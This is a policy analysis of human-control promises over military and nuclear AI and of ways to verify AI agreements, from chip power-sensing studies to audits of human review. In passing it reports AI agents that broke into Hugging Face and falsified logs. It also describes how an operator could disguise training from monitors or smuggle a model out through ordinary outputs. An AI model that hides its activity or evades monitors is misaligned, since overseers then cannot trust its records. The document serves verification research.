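General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, and the governments with nuclear weapons did not support this one. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

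The votes do not show that these governments want AI systems to launch their missiles. The resolution cites the American and Chinese statement from Lima and a British and French commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The British and French wording is broader than the Lima statement because it includes the information that leaders receive. Britain and France still voted against the resolution, perhaps because they were willing to declare a policy of their own but not to accept a demand from other states.

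### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Before meeting Xi in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is"; at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

The United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), called the dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements. The ministry kept using the term "artificial intelligence", however, and said only that it respected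 the American wording.

The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

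Even an honest company may not immediately know what to report. VOA cites a recent case in which nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead official on relations with China, said the dialogue had been established. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he was still expecting an exchange of practices for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue by 24 November.

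### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The broadest promise is also the least documented. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

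Bessent's first statement covers every military decision, while the others cover only major actions or operations. A single drone strike would fall under the first but perhaps not under the others.

The Chinese account is much more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. The article does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

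Bessent may still have described a real agreement. Xi's general phrase could include military decisions, and Trump himself told reporters that the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But neither government has published a text, and Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent left it unclear whether the leaders had agreed on any written mechanism. The Lima statement is therefore much firmer evidence of what China has accepted.

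Seven weeks before Bessent's interview, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command is compatible with the Shenzhen understanding, at least on a loose reading. If a general ordered an offensive and left thousands of individual attacks to autonomous drones, a person would still have launched the operation.

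### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

A larger group of states has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

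Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the elements in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that the laws of war apply to it, and require enough control and human judgement to comply with those laws. They also cover ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible. His summary includes no inspections or other means for one state to verify another's compliance. The text calls for legal reviews of weapons, but each state would conduct its own.

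An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On the last day of the September talks, in den Bosch explained that the final description was based on what a system could do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose. Describing weapons by capability avoids the difficulty that inspectors face with chlorine, whose status as a weapon depends on its intended use.

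But many weapons that can attack autonomously can also wait for an operator's approval. Testing such a weapon could show that the rules apply to it, but not how soldiers had used it. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that personnel have picked out and a class of targets within which the system chooses for itself, but the wreckage of a tank would not show which had happened.

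Governments disagreed even about what they had accepted. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said, according to a United Nations transcript, that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Those are among the things an inspector might most want to see. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria feared a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute.

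The convention's Review Conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

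Nakamitsu said a binding treaty was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews). Accounts of the decision describe no verification system. The experts could still propose one, but Russia and Turkey have already opposed much of what it would require.

### What would break each promise

Several of these texts are not binding, so "breach" here means only an act that contradicts what a state has said or endorsed. The incident channel has no published rules, so its entry is inferred from the channel's stated purpose.

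| Promise | Act that would break it | Who could observe the act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | An AI system settles a decision to use nuclear weapons | People inside the command system; a rival would see only the launch | During the decision, or later from surviving records |
| UN resolution, 2025 | A state gives up human control or oversight of a nuclear command system | Its own officers and engineers | When they make the change; outsiders might learn only from a leak |
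| US–China dialogue, 2026 | One side refuses to hold the promised exchange | Both governments | When the deadline passes |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | One side ignores a call or hides a serious incident | The caller would notice silence, but might not notice a hidden incident | At once for a call; perhaps never for a hidden incident |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | A major military operation begins with no person involved | The attacker's own personnel | At the start, or later from records and witnesses |
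| Geneva elements, 2026 | Armed forces use an autonomous weapon without the required control and judgement | Its operators, and perhaps investigators | During the attack, or later from records |

Outsiders can easily check the dialogue because it requires only a meeting, but the promises that would restrain armed forces more are much harder to check.

Promises of human control are in one respect even harder to verify than a no-first-use pledge. A country hit by a nuclear weapon would usually know that someone had used one first. It would not know whether a president had weighed the decision or an AI system had made it, because the missile would look the same. Conventional attacks already raise this problem. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in individual attacks.

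### People who are present but do not decide

Bessent's first sentence refers to decisions "that SI makes", with people "involved". Read literally, it allows the AI system to decide as long as someone takes part. That person might set the goal beforehand, approve each action, or only watch a screen with the power to intervene.

Suppose an AI system proposes 120 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, which leaves 30 seconds per target. A careful officer with good information might reject some, while a tired one might approve them all unread. In the second case the system's output determines every decision, although the officer formally makes them. An outsider watching the command post would see an officer pressing a button in both cases.

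If an AI system reported an incoming attack and recommended nuclear retaliation, a president with a few minutes to respond might have no independent way to check the report. The president would still give the order, so both governments could claim to have kept the Lima promise. Before modern AI, General Butler described a similar bias towards launch in American war plans.

The UN resolution addresses this danger more directly than the Lima statement. Its preamble mentions shorter response times, misleading outputs and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that some language models have been more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also cites an incident in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, when false intelligence from an AI system almost brought Washington and Beijing to war. Both kinds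 of error can occur even when humans keep the authority to launch.

### Are unverifiable promises worth making?

War on the Rocks argues that the September arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control, because they restrict neither country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

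There is a good case for the incident channel, because each government can find out whether the other answers, and a channel that works only some of the time may still prevent a mistake. Its record with China is not encouraging, though. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University whose doubts are cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, writes that Beijing may need days to settle on a response. Such a delay would be especially serious with AI systems that could escalate a cyber conflict within minutes.

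War on the Rocks suggests that departures from shared expectations could give early warning, but only if the other side can see them. That is harder with promises on human control. Under the Vienna Document, governments could compare the number of troops in an exercise with the number declared, but they have no comparable figure for how much an officer relies on an AI system.

Critics focus on the missing definitions. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained which operations are "major" or how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out. Either government could give AI a great deal of authority and still claim to have complied.

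Shortly before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, proposed that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He also proposed explicit bans on letting AI independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who took part in the same unofficial US–China dialogue as Jiang, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

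Jiang is right that a definition has to come first. START's negotiators needed 124 definitions for objects that inspectors could see and touch, and "human control" is much less concrete than "missile". A definition could also settle some disputes without inspections. If both governments agreed that approving a target without review did not count as control, neither could openly defend the practice. But the definition would not reveal whether officers were secretly approving targets that way. A definition based on specific steps, such as who must approve an attack and what they must review first, would give a future inspector more to check than the word "meaningful" does.

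The vagueness may also be deliberate. Russia would probably have blocked a text in Geneva that prescribed particular forms of control, and the United States and China are both adding AI to their armed forces. A government may still have reason to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, because it would suffer from its own system's mistakes. That makes the Lima promise more credible than its lack of verification suggests. That reason is weaker for drones and cyberattacks, where commanders may gain more from speed and lose less from a single error.

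## How far do the lessons carry over to verifying how AI is used?

Promises of human control are about decisions, but most technical work on verifying AI agreements is about computer chips. Chips and the data centres that hold them are AI's closest equivalent to missile launchers, because they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. A large training run, in which thousands of chips work together to produce a new model, resembles a military exercise that a state has to announce. Delegation to AI resembles operational posture, because the hardware looks the same however much people rely on the AI.

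| In arms control | In AI | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers and silos | Chips and data centres | Roughly how many there are, and where |
| A notifiable exercise | A large training run | That one is under way, if it is big enough |
| The warheads on a particular missile | The model running on particular chips | Little without the operator's cooperation |
| Alert status, launch orders and intentions | Which decisions people leave to the system | Very little from the hardware |

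AI chips are more like Iran's centrifuges than missile launchers in two ways. A missile silo has only one use, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Chips are also small enough to move by lorry.

### Why proposals start with computing power

Developers of advanced AI need chips, data and algorithms, and chips are the easiest of these to track. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used this fact to make an early case for verification. He suggested building mechanisms into AI chips, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and having inspectors confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, expected the main obstacles to be secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent. States had overcome similar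 obstacles in nuclear arms control, and he thought they could do so again if engineers first found affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them.

He also recommended starting with a limited system that could grow. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, and later all declared nuclear facilities. It began looking seriously for undeclared facilities only after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

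Later writers kept the same foundation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up very little space. Daley adds that a large training run can produce evidence before the model is finished. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to several months. Inspectors who arrived within 36 hours, as the Stockholm rules required for military exercises, would usually find the run still going.

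*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off. START similarly confined mobile missile launchers to declared areas in peacetime.

Governments worry about what AI systems can do, and computing power is only a proxy for that, one that may become outdated. Daley notes that better algorithms let a developer achieve more with a training run below the agreed threshold. "Reasoning" models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences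 against them.

Counting chips also doesn't show who uses them or for what. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use. They review methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, but acknowledge that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Researchers have recently begun testing whether an outsider can tell what a chip is doing. They mostly try to distinguish training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, from inference, which uses the finished model to answer questions or make recommendations. An agreement might allow inference freely and require states to declare large training runs.

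Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and 25 kinds of other computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's numbers at the end of each step. The chip can also report its own power use, but its operator could fake those reports, whereas the sensor would belong to the inspector.

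The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The software caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, even when the disguise was new to it. The most successful disguise mixed small updates, affecting only a few of the model's numbers, into long stretches of ordinary inference. The software caught between 48 and 88 per cent of this training at first, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, which a reliable count of chips would make harder to arrange.

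Kimpson (2026) reversed the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. His software learned the pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything else, instead of learning what forbidden training looks like. On a day of recordings from one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

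This method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which the verifier must make on the operator's own chip. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training, split into 18 samples, to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The software then missed all the training that ran unrestricted alongside inference. The verifier would not have noticed the problem from the software's behaviour on permitted work, or by testing it with ordinary training, because it still caught more than 99 per cent of that. The INF Treaty's neutron checks also depended on reference readings, but technicians from both countries took those.

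These are good results for a single chip, but a data centre may have a hundred thousand. One false alarm every nine hours per chip would become more than 1,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to combine the readings, which seems feasible for large training runs because such runs would disturb many chips at once. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to evade it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) deals with whole facilities but tests its detector only on simulated measurements.

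Other methods are still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that would compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier would keep only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and compare the results.

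If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or 96 per cent, chance of finding at least one misreported record. That chance does not depend on the size of the data centre. Nuclear inspectors sampled missiles on the same principle, but could make only a few inspections a year. The design's main weakness is that an operator could hide information in the AI system's ordinary answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. They say the design still needs to be tested empirically, and they leave it to others to judge whether the declared work is allowed.

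*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes security hardware that would let operators prove facts about a training run, such as how much computing power it used. If operators could account for nearly all the significant work in a data centre this way, they could also make a limited claim about what had not happened there.

Even if all of this worked, it would reveal little about delegation. An AI system that recommends a target performs the same inference whether an officer studies the recommendation for an hour or never opens it, so a sensor on the power cable would record the same current.

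### Seventy-two seconds a case

Evidence about delegation has to come from the people and procedures around the AI system. For example, an agency might decide 2,000 cases a day, such as visa applications or reports of suspicious ships. An AI system recommends a decision in each case, but the rules require a person to make it. Five reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 5 × 8 × 3,600 = 144,000 seconds a day between them, or an average of 72 seconds per case. An hour of breaks in each shift would reduce this to 63 seconds.

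| Time needed for a careful review | Most cases five reviewers could handle in a day | Reviewers needed for all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 2,000 | 5 |
| 3 minutes | 800 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 240 | 42 |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 125 |

An auditor who knows the caseload and the staff rota can therefore disprove some claims without opening a case file. If a careful review takes ten minutes, the reviewers can have carefully reviewed at most 240 cases, or 12 per cent. They must have relied on the AI system or decided in haste in the rest. The auditor would first need to find out how long a careful review takes, perhaps by asking experienced staff to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI system's recommendations.

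The average doesn't show how reviewers divide their time, and they may divide it sensibly. If they spend ten minutes on each of the 100 hardest cases, they still have 44 seconds for each of the other 1,900, which may be enough if those are simple. But if the AI system selects the hard cases, it also largely determines the outcomes of the rest.

Evidence that reviewers had enough time does not prove that they used it to think. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for policy and development research, warns that people are likely to skip checking an AI system's output if checking takes a lot of mental effort. The paper offers this as a lesson for designers and does not measure how often it happens in agencies like this one. Still, an agency with 42 reviewers could easily pass the time test while its staff approved every recommendation. As with missile readiness, the evidence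 can rule out some possibilities but cannot show what people did.

An agency could also manipulate the figures. It could put people on the rota who spend the day on other work, or program the software to keep each file open for several minutes before accepting an approval. It could call the AI system's rejections "preliminary screening" and leave them out of the caseload. An auditor might detect some of this by comparing the rota with payroll and login records, or by tracing a sample of applications from the day they arrived.

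A better test would be for the auditor to plant cases in which the recommendation is clearly wrong and see how often reviewers reject it. If they reject 5 per cent of ordinary recommendations and 70 per cent of the planted errors, they are evidently reading the files. If they reject 5 per cent of both, they are probably rejecting cases at random, perhaps to meet a quota. The agency must not know which cases are planted, but someone has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. A national audit office could probably arrange this at a visa agency, but it's much harder to imagine a government letting a rival insert false targets into its military command system.

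A chip count would also miss this kind of delegation, because the agency needs so little computing. If the AI system processes 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, for each case, it processes 20 million a day. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a large data centre can produce about 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, one chip could do the day's work in less than three hours. A large model would need several chips at once, but the total computing would still be trivial compared with a training run.

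### Four approaches from arms control

The nearest equivalent of taking the warhead off a missile is a physical barrier between the AI system and the weapons. A system that recommends targets would have no electronic connection to them, so a person would have to enter each order at a separate terminal. Inspectors could trace the cables and test the terminal. They would catch a system that could fire on its own, and a state would have to install new equipment to remove the barrier. A barrier that exists only in software would offer much less assurance, because an engineer could remove it in seconds.

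Even a physical barrier would not stop an officer from copying every recommendation into the terminal without considering it. Inspectors also could not be sure of finding every hidden connection. Cankaya and colleagues list radio signals, power lines and heat as ways to carry information out of an apparently isolated facility. Commanders would also object to the delay from manual entry, particularly with drones that have to react faster than a person can type.

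Notification and observation would suit large training runs better. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any run above a certain amount of computing power and allow monitoring of it. An undeclared run would be a violation whatever its purpose, like an undeclared exercise under the Stockholm rules. The agreement would make surprises less likely without limiting what either side could build. But a developer could exploit the same weakness that Russia did with its exercises, by dividing one large run among several companies or countries to keep each part below the threshold. Monitors would also have to detect violations early, since a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, Daley writes, "provides information, not a warning".

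Governments could also announce changes in what they delegate to AI, for example before a system takes over a new class of military decisions, and invite observers to an exercise at a command post. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that formal limits on military AI may be premature and that transparency measures could come first. Observers could learn how officers are supposed to work with the system, but they would probably miss a gradual increase in reliance on it. Officers who know they are being watched may also review the system's recommendations more carefully than usual.

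Another approach is to limit equipment that only the forbidden use needs. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, while inference sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes restricting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, the chips in a group of 128 could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, which would be enough to serve users but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading anyone's data. The limit would weaken if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

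It would not restrict delegation, because it allows inference. A closer equivalent for weapons would be a ban on armed drones that cannot receive an order to stop. Once launched, such a drone can only act without supervision, so finding one would be as telling as finding one of the nuclear landmines in Li Bin's proposed treaty. Finding a drone with a working radio would prove little, since its operator may never use the radio.

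Finally, some restraint is worthwhile even if the other side cheats. Having people check nuclear warnings, like giving up launch on warning, protects a government from its own system's errors whatever its rival does. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the Cold War idea of Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one side takes a modest step on its own and invites the other to match it. He thinks it could work for AI because every major power has an interest in avoiding disaster.

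This approach does not detect violations, and it works only where mistakes would harm a state more than delay would. It may still help later verification, because a government that records how its officers use AI, in order to find its own mistakes, will have evidence it could show to others if relations improve.

### What is easier and harder than with weapons

Unlike a missile, software can keep a record of how it has been used. In a tamper-evident log, each entry can contain a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing or deleting an entry leaves a detectable mismatch. Such a log could show when a recommendation appeared, who approved it, how long the file was open and which version of the model was running. It could not show whether the approving officer was paying attention, or reveal a decision made outside the system.

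Routine decisions also recur, so auditors can sample them. The agency in the example makes 730,000 decisions a year. If its reviewers had approved 1 per cent of them without opening the file, an auditor who drew 300 decisions at random would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one such approval. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are too rare to sample. Auditors could watch exercises, but people may act differently when they know the launch isn't real. Sampling is therefore most useful for everyday decisions, about which states have promised least, and almost useless for the nuclear decision that the Lima statement covers.

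Software is also easy to change. An engineer could switch a system from recommending actions to carrying them out, and switch it back before an inspector arrived. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving to users. Those outsiders had only public documents and ordinary access, so an inspector with treaty rights might do better. A continuous log could catch a brief change, as sensors on silo doors could have caught crews refitting warheads. But it would work only if every decision passed through the logging system.

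Rules for AI may also go out of date faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the inspection procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. They also expect inspectors to be hard to recruit. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

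Armed forces control their missiles, but most AI chips and models belong to companies and serve civilians. A treaty between governments would therefore need national laws that require companies to keep records and admit inspectors. The number of people involved helps verification because it provides more potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the most readily available forms of verification, since they need no new technology. They doubt that such programmes would reveal secret projects with few staff. But reviewers in a large agency would know whether they were reading the files, and no sensor could establish this as well.

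The hardest difference to deal with is that delegation to AI can grow without an order, whereas a missile does not go on alert because its crew is busy. If the agency's caseload rises from 500 to 2,000 a day while the staff stays the same, the time for each case falls from 288 seconds to 72, and reviewers may rely more on the AI. An inspector who compared this year's regulations with last year's would find no difference, because no official has changed the rules or given the AI new authority. Reviewers under pressure might also paste files into a chatbot on their own phones, which an inspector could not detect from the agency's log or a count of its chips.

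A rule could set a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Attention is hard to observe, so auditors would count cases instead, much as New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Like other substitutes, the count would be imperfect, since a quick and competent reviewer might exceed the limit while an inattentive one could stay well below it.

### Separating evidence from secrets

Anyone who monitors AI closely enough to detect violations will also learn other things. Daley gives examples from data centres. A series of reports on total computing use alone may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. An adversary can combine such data with satellite images and job advertisements, and can store it until it has better AI systems to analyse it.

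Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying will restrict what it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country will use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis may not help, because it also makes secrets easier to find while looking for violations.

Daley therefore requires what he calls "filterability": inspectors can obtain evidence of compliance without obtaining other information. The inspected country must also be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The covers on warheads during New START inspections were a simple form of filterability. Daley cites work that has measured and reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that monitoring advanced computing could meet his requirement against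 a determined state.

Some of the technology exists. Confidential Computing, a security feature on some AI chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. The pilot's partners were also willing to cooperate, which made it much easier than an inspection between rivals would be.

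The requirement would be harder to meet for delegation than for training. To verify a training run, inspectors might need only a statement that it stayed below a threshold. To verify that officers exercise judgement, they would want to know how often and when the officers overrule the AI system. That information would also show a rival when the system makes mistakes and how to provoke them. A secure facility could limit its report to whether the officers had met an agreed standard, but each government would first have to let the facility examine records of real military decisions.

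Daley recommends that scientists from several countries start testing possible methods together before governments fix their positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, developing ideas that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Their work took two decades, and Daley thinks there will be less time for AI. He proposes short rounds of testing that measure what each method can detect, how much information it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.
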